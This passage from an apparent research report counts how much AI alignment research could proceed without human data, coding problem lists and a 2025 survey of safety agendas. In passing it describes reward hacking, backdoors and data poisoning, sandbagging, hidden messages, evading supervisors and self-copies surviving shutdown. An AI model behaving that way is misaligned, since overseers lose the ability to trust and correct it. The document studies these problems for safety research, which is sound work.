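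*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes the stronger claim that an agent can't avoid side effects unless it understands the value of everything around it. But Kumar and Garrabrant put impact measures among the work that doesn't rely on human modelling. They disagree about whether some general measure of change would protect most of what people value without anyone listing it. If such a measure exists, the side-effects problem would pass even with the objective unknown, and three of the five problems would qualify. Nobody had found one by 2018, when Everitt, Lea and Hutter called the measurement of impact a major open question in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The problems are coded here on the assumption that choosing a measure requires a value judgment.

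Reward hacking also has a version without people, the "delusion box" environment, in which an agent can distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning a high reward. Amodei and colleagues suggest richer versions, such as a physics simulation in which the agent could bend the light reaching its sensors, and they count a method as successful if the agent pursues the external objective anyway. But if an office robot is rewarded for using cleaning supplies and pours bleach down the drain, this is a hack only because the designer intended something else. The problem could be split, because stopping an agent from exploiting a buffer overflow in its reward code, perhaps with formal verification or a sandbox, is useful even if nobody knows the right objective. That part would pass on either reading, but the whole item wouldn't.

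Scalable oversight looks like the hardest of the five to separate from people. Amodei and colleagues' example of an objective is how happy a user would be with a robot's work after inspecting it for a few hours. But the first experiment they propose, in a setting they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning, has no user. The agent sees its reward in only some episodes, but the researchers score it on all of them. They suggest starting with cartpole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes. An agent could ignore the other 90%, but it could learn faster by using them to improve its model of how the cart and pole move, or by training a predictor to fill in the missing rewards. The next step is Atari games, where the agent might learn that the score on the screen tracks the real reward. In a harder variant,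 the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. After these experiments, they suggest that a person might supply the rewards.

The cartpole version keeps the scarcity of human feedback but leaves out its errors. Every reward the agent sees is correct, whereas a person inspecting an office can miss something or be fooled. A researcher could add errors with a program that sometimes gives wrong scores, but would have to study people to learn which errors they actually make.

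For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues want a set of toy environments with pitfalls that a careful agent could predict. Everitt and colleagues describe two attempts at a related problem, in which a detector learns to block catastrophic actions. One research group trained its detector on examples that a person provided, and prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and many in complex ones. Another group needed no human examples because it trained its detector on the agent's own past catastrophes, which made catastrophes less frequent but didn't eliminate them. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't show how much the human examples helped.

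Distributional shift has the clearest mathematical form. A model learns from inputs *x* and labels *y* drawn from a distribution *p*₀, and then faces a distribution *p*\*. Suppose the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't, so that *p*₀(*y* | *x*) = *p*\*(*y* | *x*). The expected loss *L* on the new distribution is then

E\*[*L*(*x*, *y*)] = E₀[(*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)) *L*(*x*, *y*)],

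where the expectations are over *p*\* and *p*₀. A researcher can therefore estimate performance on the new distribution by reweighting the old data. The estimate becomes very noisy when the distributions are far apart, and the assumption behind it can't be tested without new labels. None of this requires people. The experiment that Amodei and colleagues propose does, because it asks for a speech recognizer that knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech. The general problem passes, and the demonstration fails on human data.

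The hypothesis stands, provided nobody finds a general impact measure. The broad count includes all five items if someone supplies the objective. Otherwise it includes at most two, because someone still has to specify which losses are catastrophic. The strict count is zero either way, since none of the five items contains a claim that a proof or construction would settle.

Researchers soon built such versions. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned four of the five problems into small grid puzzles. It notes that the OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments, already had scalable oversight tasks in cartpole, so by the end of 2017 all five problems existed in a form without people. But research on learning objectives was moving toward using human judgment. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that learned a reward function from a person's comparisons of short video clips,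 another that learned an Atari game from 15 minutes of human feedback, and a proposal for debate between AI systems. Work now called scalable oversight mostly depends on human judgment or on language models.

### MIRI's agent foundations agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's plan for theory that would be useful whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred. It discusses six topics, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each. Realistic world-models are about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Decision theory is about how an ideal agent would choose. Logical uncertainty is about confidence in mathematical claims that an agent hasn't had time to prove or refute, and Vingean reflection is about reasoning about agents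 smarter than the reasoner. The other two topics are corrigibility (getting an agent to cooperate when its programmers correct it) and value specification.

All six topics pass except value specification. Corrigibility is the least obvious pass because it involves human programmers, but two of the three approaches that Everitt and colleagues describe work the same way whoever presses the shutdown button. A designer can make an agent indifferent to shutdown by changing its reward, or build an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen. The third approach makes the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats a shutdown command as evidence that it should stop. This approach relies on an assumption about the operator, because the agent may ignore a command from someone it expects to make mistakes.

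Soares and Fallenstein also take an objective as given, but explicitly. People describe their goals with notions like money or flourishing, which are hard to locate in a physical model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein set those notions aside and ask how to score an agent by the amount of diamond it produces, with diamond defined by its atomic structure. Even this is difficult, because the agent's model might be a program that simulates quantum physics, in which nothing corresponds neatly to an atom. They call this the ontology identification problem. They leave the search for human goals to value specification, so the codes for the other five topics don't depend on whether anyone knows the objective.

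Still, the strict count is zero. Naturalized induction, a problem within realistic world-models, shows why. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that sees one bit at a time from an environment outside itself. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and is scored on how well it predicts the next bit. An agent inside its environment should consider only environments that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which environments those are, how to weight them and how to score the agent. Answering these questions requires a definition, and no proof would settle whether a proposed definition was the right one.

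A problem may get a formal statement only when it is solved. Someone who classified logical uncertainty in 2014 would have found no formal statement to prove. In 2016, MIRI announced a major breakthrough on the topic. Everitt and colleagues report that the resulting theory, by Garrabrant and others, led to several theorems about systems that reason consistently about their own computations.

Soares and Fallenstein also chose agenda problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and impossible to delegate safely to machines. They omitted program verification, which they call absolutely crucial, because many people already worked on it. Verification is among the most formal kinds of research, so omitting it lowers the strict count.

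The rule about delegation matters more for a science-only AI. When the objective is unknown, the list with the highest share of problems that don't depend on people consists of problems its authors didn't want to hand over to AI. One reason is that no AI problem can be safely given to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to deceive its programmers. A lack of human models might reduce that danger by making deception harder. The other reason, which applies to any AI, is that people need some theory of a problem to know what they are asking for. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise one's confidence in claims, and they couldn't be sure what that request meant. So although five out of six topics don't depend on people, the share that people could safely delegate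 may be smaller.

In 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, on machine learning (Taylor et al., 2016), which concerns people somewhat more than the first. One of the agenda's eight areas is imitating humans, and another is helping an overseer, such as a human, assess a system. With the objective unknown, five of the eight areas pass (63%), compared with 83% for the earlier agenda.

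### Two later lists for machine learning researchers

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) revised the 2016 list. They added problems that had come with large pretrained models and, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, broadened the scope of safety to include monitoring and systemic effects. They concentrated on experimental work because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers, and they left policy, privacy, fairness and ethics to others. They listed 14 problems under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Two of these problems, using machine learning for cybersecurity and using it to improve leaders' decisions, aren't alignment research on the definition used here, which leaves 12.

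Rare events, adversarial attacks, anomaly detection, calibration and backdoors pass on either reading. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A researcher can check this on data from a simulator. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can trigger later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest planting hidden functions in models to see whether detection methods find them, which researchers could do with small networks. All five problems also have parts that need people, such as calibrating a language model's paragraph-length answers.

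Another three problems pass only if the objective is supplied: turning values into actions, proxy gaming and unintended consequences. Proxy gaming is close to reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it partly as a robustness problem, because an agent that maximizes a learned reward will look for errors in it, much as an attacker looks for inputs that fool a classifier. A researcher can study that with an invented reward. The remaining four problems fail. Value learning needs records of what people find pleasant or fair, and value clarification needs philosophical analysis that Hendrycks and colleagues say isn't strictly scientific. Work on hazardous capabilities requires deciding which capabilities are hazardous. Honest output fails because the item is about language models.

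Counting only the problems under the heading "Alignment" would give a very different answer, because none of those five passes when the objective is unknown. The work that doesn't involve humans is all under robustness and monitoring, which some researchers would call safety but not alignment.

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) wrote a much longer list, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about big enough for a dissertation. They mainly wanted to help new researchers find a project. They chose challenges relevant to current and forthcoming language models, and preferred ones that weren't speculative. Three of the 18, on misuse, economic effects and governance, fall outside alignment research. The other 15 are all about language models, so they fail because of the human text in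 the training data.

If that inherited dependence doesn't count, six of the 15 pass: in-context learning, the effects of scale, reasoning, safety among several agents, interpretability, and data poisoning. The other nine depend on people in another way. For example, safety evaluations partly rely on crowdworkers, and someone has to decide which values a model should encode.

Coding each challenge as a whole also hides some individual questions that pass every test. For example, Anwar and colleagues discuss in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. They ask whether a suitable prompt could make a fixed model approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. If so, it might be impossible to train a model so that no prompt can make it misbehave. They cite a proof that this is possible for a relatively small transformer,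 the architecture behind most language models, but the proof uses hand-picked weights and unrealistically long prompts. They say the question is still open for other architectures, with little or no work on it so far. This question is mathematical and involves no human text, so it belongs in the strict count.

Answers to such questions may not apply to language models. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with 2*L* layers can carry out *L* steps of gradient descent on a small network, along with experiments in which transformers learned statistical tasks such as linear regression. But they say it isn't clear whether models trained on language work this way. A science-only AI could prove more theorems about transformers, but people would still have to test whether the theorems describe how real models behave.

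### The codings side by side

The next table gives a code to every heading in the four lists. The codes are this report's own, and no second coder has checked them. An item passes if it belongs in the broad count.

| List | Passes either way | Passes only with the objective supplied | Fails only because of a model's training text | Fails for other reasons | Not alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
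| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Realistic world-models; decision theory; logical uncertainty; Vingean reflection; corrigibility | None | None | Value specification | None |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Safe exploration; distributional shift | Side effects; reward hacking; scalable oversight | None | None | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Rare events; adversarial attacks; anomaly detection; calibration; backdoors | Values into action; proxy gaming; unintended consequences | Honest output | Hazardous capabilities; value learning; value clarification | Cybersecurity; leaders' decisions |
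| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | None | None | In-context learning; effects of scale; reasoning; multi-agent safety; interpretability; poisoning and backdoors | Estimating capabilities; agent risks; safety-performance trade-offs; pretraining; finetuning; evaluations; jailbreaks; choice of values; trustworthiness | Misuse; economic effects; governance |

This gives the following broad counts:

| List | Items | Objective supplied | Objective unknown | Objective unknown, ignoring training text |
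|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | 6 | 5 (83%) | 5 (83%) | 5 (83%) |
| Amodei and colleagues | 5 | 5 (100%) | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) | 6 (50%) |
| Anwar and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 | 6 (40%) |
| All four together | 38 | 18 (47%) | 12 (32%) | 19 (50%) |

The strict count of headings is zero for every list, because a heading such as "decision theory" only names an area in which someone might later find something to prove. The strict count is therefore informative only for lists that state individual problems.

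If the objective is unknown and inherited dependence doesn't count, the three lists for machine learning researchers give figures between 40% and 50%. These are closer together than one might expect from lists written over eight years, but the lists are short, and changing one code moves the 2016 figure by 20 percentage points.

Between 2021 and 2024 the broad count fell from 42% to zero, mainly because the systems under study changed. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate backdoors with a face recognition system that lets in anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry, and a researcher could study the same problem in a small network trained on generated data. Anwar and colleagues ask about backdoors in language models, including ones that an attacker creates by poisoning the pretraining text, so the problem now depends on human data.

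None of these lists is recent enough to describe the field in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project agenda and the Singapore Consensus, both from 2025, still need to be coded by whether each problem can be formalized, and their purposes will also affect the result. A list for mathematicians, the audience of Levine's 2026 article, should have a high share of formalizable problems simply because of its readers.

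Safety lists also leave out most research on AI ethics. In the *Mind the Gap!* survey, 44.6% of the 6,442 papers matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both. If ethics papers counted as alignment research and none of them passed, a share computed from the safety-only papers would fall by about half.

### Counting the same problem twice

The lists overlap, which complicates merging them to reduce the influence of any one author. Everitt and colleagues compared several agendas and found seven recurring clusters of problems: value specification, reliability, corrigibility, security, safe learning, intelligibility and societal consequences. Safe exploration and distributional shift are on both the 2016 list and DeepMind's. Much of the overlap is harder to see because the names differ. Corrigibility, for instance, appears as error-tolerant design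 in the 2014 MIRI agenda and is closely related to DeepMind's safe interruptibility.

Sometimes one list names a whole problem while another names its parts. Everitt and colleagues treat side effects and reward gaming as parts of value specification. Value specification fails the test even when the objective is supplied, because finding the objective is the whole task, but side effects and reward gaming pass. If these entries were merged, the resulting item could get either code, depending on which list its name came from.

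MIRI made its own map in 2016, matching its two agendas with the list by Amodei and colleagues. The map has 21 topic names on 14 lines. One line groups "impact measures", "domesticity" and "avoiding negative side effects", and another groups "informed oversight" with "scalable oversight". With the objective unknown, 14 of the 21 names pass (67%). If each line counts once and a line with mixed codes fails, 10 of 14 pass (71%). Naturalized induction and ontology identification have their own lines, although Soares and Fallenstein treat them as parts of realistic world-models. Without those two lines, 8 of 12 pass (67%). Repetition hardly changes the share because it affects passing and failing items about equally.

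The same is roughly true of the four lists in the tables. Five pairs of items are close matches:

- side effects and unintended consequences
- reward hacking and proxy gaming
- distributional shift and rare events
- value specification and value learning
- the two items on backdoors

Counting each pair once leaves 33 problems. The two backdoor items have different codes, so the share with the objective unknown changes from 32% to either 30% or 33%, depending on which code is used. The share with the objective supplied drops from 47% to between 42% and 45%.

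Repeated problems distort the share more when they are mostly of one type. *AI Safety Gridworlds* repeats side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration, all of which pass with the objective supplied. Adding just those four to the 38 items would raise the share from 47% to 52% without adding a new problem. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reuses the four main headings of Hendrycks and colleagues, so merging it too would count those areas again.

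A merged list can also give too much weight to problems that few people study. Of the seven clusters, societal consequences fall outside alignment research, and value specification fails. Intelligibility probably fails too, since someone has to test whether people understand an explanation. The other four pass, giving a share of four out of six, or 67%. Everitt and colleagues also name five problems that had received less attention, such as an agent that creates copies of itself that survive its shutdown. All five pass, and including them raises the share to 82%.

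The choice of lists affects the estimate more than any of this. With the objective unknown, the four lists together give a share of 32%, which rises to 52% without the list by Anwar and colleagues.

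## Sorting surveys of current research

A survey of published work shows what people worked on, whereas the problem lists show what their authors wanted others to work on. A survey can also be more recent. The most detailed is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025 and divides the field into research agendas. Arb, a research consultancy, didn't sort the agendas by whether they depend on people, so the shares below come from recounting and recoding the review's entries.

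### What the survey contains

Arb defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. This is slightly wider than the definition of alignment research used here. In principle, the survey leaves out policy, most work on misuse, and general tests of capability.

The team collected links to every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum, where much of the theoretical work appears. It added other people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter, for a total of about 3,300 candidates. According to *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, a language model then filtered the links and assigned them to agendas, but it missed things systematically, so people went through the filtered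 links again by hand. The team had drafted its list of agendas by hand. It later tried having a model revise the list to fit the papers, but the results were poor. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team then asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best.

Each entry describes an agenda in a sentence or two and explains how it might help. Five other fields are useful for sorting.

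| Field | What Arb recorded |
|---|---|
| General approach | Engineering (improving outputs by trial), behavioural (relating inputs to outputs), cognitive (understanding algorithms), or maths/philosophy (supplying concepts for the rest) |
| Target case | How hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter: average, pessimistic or worst-case |
| Problems addressed | Which of 13 standard alignment problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded |
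| Estimated staff | Usually a range of full-time equivalents, such as 10–50 |
| Outputs | Papers and posts from the year |

Researchers working on heuristic explanations, for example, want to predict what a neural network will do on rare inputs by reasoning about its weights, without running it on a large sample. Arb's entry on this agenda labels the approach "cognitive" and "maths/philosophy" and the target "worst-case". It links the work to two problems, estimates the staff at 1 to 10 people, and lists five outputs.

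### Agendas, outputs and staff

Excluding the entries on individual companies, the survey has 74 agendas with 772 outputs. Arb gives a staff figure for 63 of the agendas. The staff column below is the sum of the midpoints of the ranges, with "100+" counted as 100.

| Section of the survey | Agendas | Outputs | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (current model behaviour) | 25 (34%) | 222 (29%) | 613 (31%) |
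| White-box safety (interpretability) | 14 (19%) | 202 (26%) | 659 (33%) |
| Safety by construction | 3 (4%) | 13 (2%) | 63.5 (3%) |
| Make AI solve it | 5 (7%) | 25 (3%) | 50 (2%) |
| Theory | 9 (12%) | 65 (8%) | 43.5 (2%) |
| Multi-agent first | 6 (8%) | 62 (8%) | 52.5 (3%) |
| Evals (tests of models) | 12 (16%) | 183 (24%) | 525.5 (26%) |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 2,007 |

Using the Theory section as a rough stand-in for formalizable research gives a share of 12%, 8% or 2%, depending on the unit. The figures differ so much because theory agendas are small. Among agendas with a staff figure, theory agendas average about 5 people, compared with 36 for the others.

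Theorists also appear to publish more per person. Among the agendas with staff figures, Theory has about 1.3 listed outputs per estimated person and the rest of the survey has 0.3. This gap probably has more to do with what the survey counts than with any difference in productivity. The survey counts a short Alignment Forum post as one output, the same as an experimental paper that took a team six months, and the survey team read every post on that forum.

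The 2% is rough because the staff ranges are wide. The share would be 6% if every theory agenda were at the top of its range and every other agenda at the bottom, and 0.5% if the extremes were reversed. Agent foundations is one of the 11 agendas without a figure, and giving it 20 people would raise the 2% to about 3%. Six of the other ten are ways of adjusting a language model's behaviour. Arb guesses that more than 500 people at AI companies do this kind of work "in some sense", and including 500 of them would lower the share to 1.7%. None of these changes would make theory a large part of the field's labour.

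Arb lets the same people appear under several agendas, so the total of 2,007 is not a headcount. Its entries on "pragmatic" interpretability and "other" interpretability list the same ten names and the same range of 30–60 people, so the total may count the same researchers twice, as 45 people (the midpoint) each time.

Some outputs are also listed more than once. A sketch of a safety case based on debate appears under three agendas, one of them in Theory. The red-teaming entry lists a tool called Petri twice, and does the same with a paper on language models as insider threats. The 772 is therefore the number of listings in the survey, and the number of separate works is smaller. Some of the printed totals are off by one. For example, the entry on training models to describe their own internals gives a total of two but lists three titles.

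Counts of agendas have a different weakness, since they depend on how a reviewer divides the field. Arb puts formal verification and the synthesis of provably correct programs under one agenda, Guaranteed-Safe AI. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a forum post, gives each its own category. Splitting Arb's agenda in two would raise the count of agendas but not the counts of outputs or staff.

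### Approach labels

Arb's labels for the general approach look like a better way to find formal work, but 27 agendas have no label. The copy of the survey on the website GreaterWrong has labels for 34 agendas, and the copy on the Alignment Forum adds labels for another 11. Two entries on the survey's own website, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and *Inference-time: Steering* (2025), add one each, for a total of 47.

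| Approach | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Engineering only | 11 |
| Behavioural only | 10 |
| Cognitive only | 10 |
| Engineering and cognitive | 7 |
| Engineering and behavioural | 4 |
| Behavioural and cognitive | 2 |
| Maths/philosophy only | 2 |
| Maths/philosophy and cognitive | 1 |

Maths/philosophy appears in 3 of the 47 labels, or 6%. The three agendas are heuristic explanations, behaviour alignment theory (formal models of when an agent would seek power or resist shutdown) and high-actuation spaces (category theory used to describe an AI system's goals independently of its hardware).

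The 6% is probably too low, because the missing labels aren't spread evenly. Five of the nine theory agendas, including agent foundations, have no label. If all five belong under maths/philosophy, the share is 8 of 74, or 11%, close to the Theory section's 12%.

Even with every label filled in, this field wouldn't measure dependence on people, because the labels describe a style of research regardless of where its information comes from. Arb gives the label "cognitivist science" to research on tiling agents, which build or become successors with the same goals. That research consists largely of proofs that need no human data. Assistance games, in which a machine has to infer what a person wants, share the label "engineering / cognitive" with debate and with sparse coding, which breaks a language model's activations into interpretable parts.

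### Coding the agendas

The coding sheet gives a more direct answer. The codes in the next table are new. They are based on Arb's short descriptions of the agendas and were checked against the listed titles, but no second coder has reviewed them. As before, an agenda passes if it belongs in the broad count.

| Code | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Passes, in the Theory section | Agent foundations; tiling agents; high-actuation spaces; heuristic explanations; behaviour alignment theory; natural abstractions |
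| Passes, outside the Theory section | Theory for aligning multiple AIs; reverse engineering; causal abstractions; learning dynamics; representation geometry; data attribution; data poisoning defence |
| Unclear, in the Theory section | Asymptotic guarantees; other corrigibility; the learning-theoretic agenda |
| Passes only with the objective supplied | Mild optimisation; reinforcement learning safety; Guaranteed-Safe AI; Scientist AI |
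| Fails only because of a model's training text | Extracting latent knowledge; lie detectors; model diffing; sparse coding; pragmatic interpretability; other interpretability; monitoring concepts; AI explanations of AIs; introspection training; tests for steganography, sandbagging, situational awareness and self-replication |
| Fails for other reasons, or is unclear | The remaining 41 |

The three unclear theory agendas show why a section heading is a poor guide. Researchers on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety process would work in the limit, given enough resources, including high-quality human data. A theorem can assume that quality and hold for any source of data, so it passes the test of replacing people with an arbitrary program. But whether real people's answers are good enough is a question about people, and one of the four listed outputs is about avoiding systematic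 human errors.

The goal of the learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs people want. Its listed outputs include regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner does than the best available strategy. These bounds have nothing to do with people, but the claim that the theory covers humans does. "Other corrigibility" is also mixed, since three of its nine outputs use cryptography to study hidden behaviour in trained models, while another argues that AI assistants should have a direct line to their developers.

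Outside the Theory section, the easiest case is theory for aligning multiple AIs. This is game theory about how AI agents would behave towards one another, and one of its outputs is about programs that simulate each other to decide whether to cooperate. It is much like Levine's problem about proof lengths, and Arb groups it with work on human institutions only because both involve more than one agent.

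The other six are about neural networks in general:

- Reverse engineering works out which algorithm a network runs.
- Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm.
- Work on learning dynamics looks for sudden changes in a network's structure during training.
- Representation geometry looks for simple structure in what networks learn.
- Data attribution measures how much one training example affected a network.
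- Data poisoning defence looks for examples that an attacker planted.

A researcher could do all of this on networks trained on generated data. For instance, they can test a data attribution method by deleting an example, retraining the network and checking whether the resulting change matches the method's prediction.

Four more agendas pass if someone supplies the objective. In Guaranteed-Safe AI, a system would produce code or plans with a guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification, which someone has to write. Mild optimisation makes an agent settle for a good-enough score, and researchers can study this by inventing a true objective. Reinforcement learning safety covers reward hacking and related failures. Scientist AI, the agenda in the survey most similar to the science-only AI, aims to build a powerful model of the world that has no goals of its own. Its supporters also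 want it to check the actions that other AI systems propose, which requires someone to decide which actions are unacceptable.

The codes give the following shares. Each row after the first two starts from the broad count, so additions in one row don't carry over to the next.

| What counts | Agendas | Outputs | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Theory section as published | 9 (12%) | 65 (8%) | 43.5 (2%) |
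| Broad count | 13 (18%) | 136 (18%) | 325 (16%) |
| With the unclear theory agendas | 16 (22%) | 155 (20%) | 341 (17%) |
| With the objective supplied | 17 (23%) | 158 (20%) | 460.5 (23%) |
| Ignoring training text | 26 (35%) | 277 (36%) | 779 (39%) |

The broad count gives nearly the same share of agendas, outputs and staff, but this is mostly luck. Reverse engineering accounts for 150 of the 325 staff. If it doesn't qualify, the shares drop to 16% of agendas, 13% of outputs and 9% of staff. If none of the six agendas on neural networks in general qualify, they drop to 9%, 8% and 2%.

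The main question is whether to classify "reverse engineering" by its description or by what most people under that heading do. The description is general, and some of the outputs fit it. One paper takes apart a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and another concerns the chess program AlphaZero. But at least seven titles name language models, and other papers probably study them without saying so in the title. Settling the question would require classifying each paper from its full text. Until then, 16% of staff seems best read as an upper bound for the broad count under the strict treatment of training text, and 2% as a lower bound.

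Ignoring training text roughly doubles the broad count. The extra agendas either inspect the internals of language models or test for something a program can score, such as whether a model can hide a message in its output (steganography) or deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). Control and chain-of-thought monitoring, which try to detect misbehavior in a model's actions or written reasoning, are borderline. Including them gives 38% of agendas, 41% of outputs and 43% of staff. The three problem lists for machine learning researchers gave 40% to 50% on the same reading, so two quite different kinds of source give roughly similar results.

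The strict count is one agenda in 74. Heuristic explanations is the only agenda whose entry clearly points to an open mathematical claim, the "computational no-coincidence conjecture". The other theory agendas name areas in which researchers prove things, as did the headings of the problem lists. Outputs would be a better unit, since a paper can contain a theorem even if its agenda has no single statement to prove. The seven passing agendas that are mainly theory have 58 outputs, or 8% of the total. Judging by their titles, not all of those outputs contain a formal statement, but some papers elsewhere in the survey do, including work on debate and on learned reward functions.

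Five of the 74 agendas arguably aren't alignment research. Measures of progress towards AGI, tests of autonomy, weapons-related tests, self-replication tests and safeguards for openly released models mostly concern capability or misuse. Leaving them out raises the broad count from 18% to 19% of agendas.

### Harder cases and formal work

Arb's target case gives some evidence on the earlier question of whether the share would rise or fall if only methods meant for superintelligence counted as alignment research. Arb's worst case is a world in which AI systems commonly seek power, deceive people without having practised, and hide messages from their overseers. Together, the copies of the survey list a target case for 46 agendas.

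| Target case | Agendas | In the broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 18 | 1 (6%) |
| Pessimistic | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Worst-case | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Mixed or varies | 4 | 0 |

The share is much higher among agendas that aim at the worst case. This makes sense, because researchers who expect a model to deceive them have less use for methods that rely on watching its behavior, and would rather have a proof or an explanation of the network's workings. The numbers are small, and 28 agendas have no target. Three of the six worst-case agendas that pass are interpretability agendas, whose codes are open to dispute. Without those three, the worst-case share is 21%, still well above the others.

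Someone who thinks alignment will be fairly easy should therefore expect little help from a science-only AI, at least for the agendas in this survey. Someone who expects the worst case has more reason to want one, but also more reason to worry about what it might be hiding.

### Problem tags

Arb's list of 13 problems comes from a 2023 post by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas that address each one. The most commonly addressed are goals that generalize wrongly to new situations (29 agendas), a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors (26), and the difficulty of specifying human values (24).

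An agenda can have several tags, so these numbers don't divide the field into separate shares. The three numbers add up to 79, which is more than the 74 agendas in the survey, and only 51 different agendas have at least one of the three tags. Across all 13 problems, there are 128 tags on 59 agendas, and the other 15 agendas have none. A single figure such as 24 of 74 is a legitimate proportion, but the proportions can't be added together, or subtracted from 100% to find what is left over.

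The problem an agenda would help with is also different from the information the research needs. Tiling agents has the tag for specifying values because an agent that rewrites itself could lose its values, but a proof that its goals survive the rewrite doesn't depend on what those goals are. Self-replication tests have no tag for values or supervisors, but they don't qualify for the broad count because they study language models.

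The tags become more useful alongside the codes.

| Problem | Agendas | In the broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Goals generalize wrongly | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Superintelligence fools human supervisors | 26 | 4 (15%) |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 | 3 (13%) |

A science-only AI would apparently help most with research on how goals generalize and least with research on specifying values. This is to be expected, since even networks trained without any human text raise the question of how they will behave in new conditions. Again, most of the nine agendas in the first row study neural networks in general, so the 31% depends on the disputed codes.

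### How far to trust the survey

The survey is shallow, as its title indicates. Its team, mostly non-specialists, spent about two hours on each entry, up from about one hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). This limits the reliability of the staff ranges and labels, which are one small team's guesses. It matters less for the descriptions of the agendas, which specialists had a chance to correct.

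The survey's omissions are a more awkward problem. Arb tried to include early and unclear work but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that is ready to be written up as a paper. Research that doesn't yet have a clear question seldom appears. If such research depends more on human judgment than finished papers do, as Africa's argument suggests, the shares above are too high. The survey also uses only public information. AI companies do a lot of unpublished work on their own language models, and including it would lower the broad count further. Including the drafts that some theorists circulate privately would raise it.

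Comparisons with earlier editions won't show whether the share is rising. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because of growth, which the team puts at around 20% a year, and partly because the team searched harder. The 2025 edition also has a different set of agendas.

At least one entry contained invented material. A reader who had worked on the research in the "Neglected Approaches" entry pointed out that all three listed outputs had made-up titles, though the links led to real papers. A critique in the same entry had a made-up title and a placeholder for a link. The reader suspected that a language model had caused the errors, since the team had used one for tasks such as extracting details from pages, and wondered how many other entries were affected. Arb has since corrected the titles. The errors didn't affect the count, because the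 links led to three real papers, but they would mislead anyone who classified the papers by title, so anyone sorting the outputs individually should open the links.

### Counts of papers

*AI Safety for Everyone*, the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, counts papers directly. About 10% of its 383 papers offer theoretical algorithms with proofs. This is close to the 8% of outputs in Arb's Theory section, but the samples are very different. The review stops in 2023 and leaves out forum posts, which make up much of Arb's Theory section.

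The 10% isn't a strict count either. Some of those proofs will fail on human data, which would lower the figure, and some papers without a new algorithm may still prove a theorem that passes, which would raise it. Nobody has measured either effect. The paper count still supports the claim that proofs make up a small part of published safety research in two samples with little in common. A strict count much above 10% would be surprising.

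Staff counts are the most useful for the science-only proposal because the speed-up formula depends on the share of researchers' time. A system that instantly did all the work in the broad count's 16% would make research as a whole at most 1.2 times as fast, or at most 1.6 times with the 39% that comes from ignoring training text. Counts of papers and agendas are easier to check but measure researchers' time less directly.

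### Research on people

Few agendas are excluded because they need new studies of people. Judging by titles, about ten of Arb's 772 outputs involved such a study. That is a little over 1%, close to the 1.1% that Silva found among safety papers at AI conferences. The true figure is higher because titles miss some cases. The ten include an experiment on how AI tools affect the productivity of experienced programmers, a test of automated phishing on human subjects, and interviews about who should receive a kidney.

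A low figure could mean that alignment research hardly needs human subjects. It could also mean that researchers trained in computer science avoid experiments they don't know how to run. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued for the second explanation in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), when both worked at OpenAI. Their example was debate, which only works if people can judge the arguments well. The language models of the time were too weak to argue properly, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments that need no machine learning, with people playing the debaters as well as the judge.

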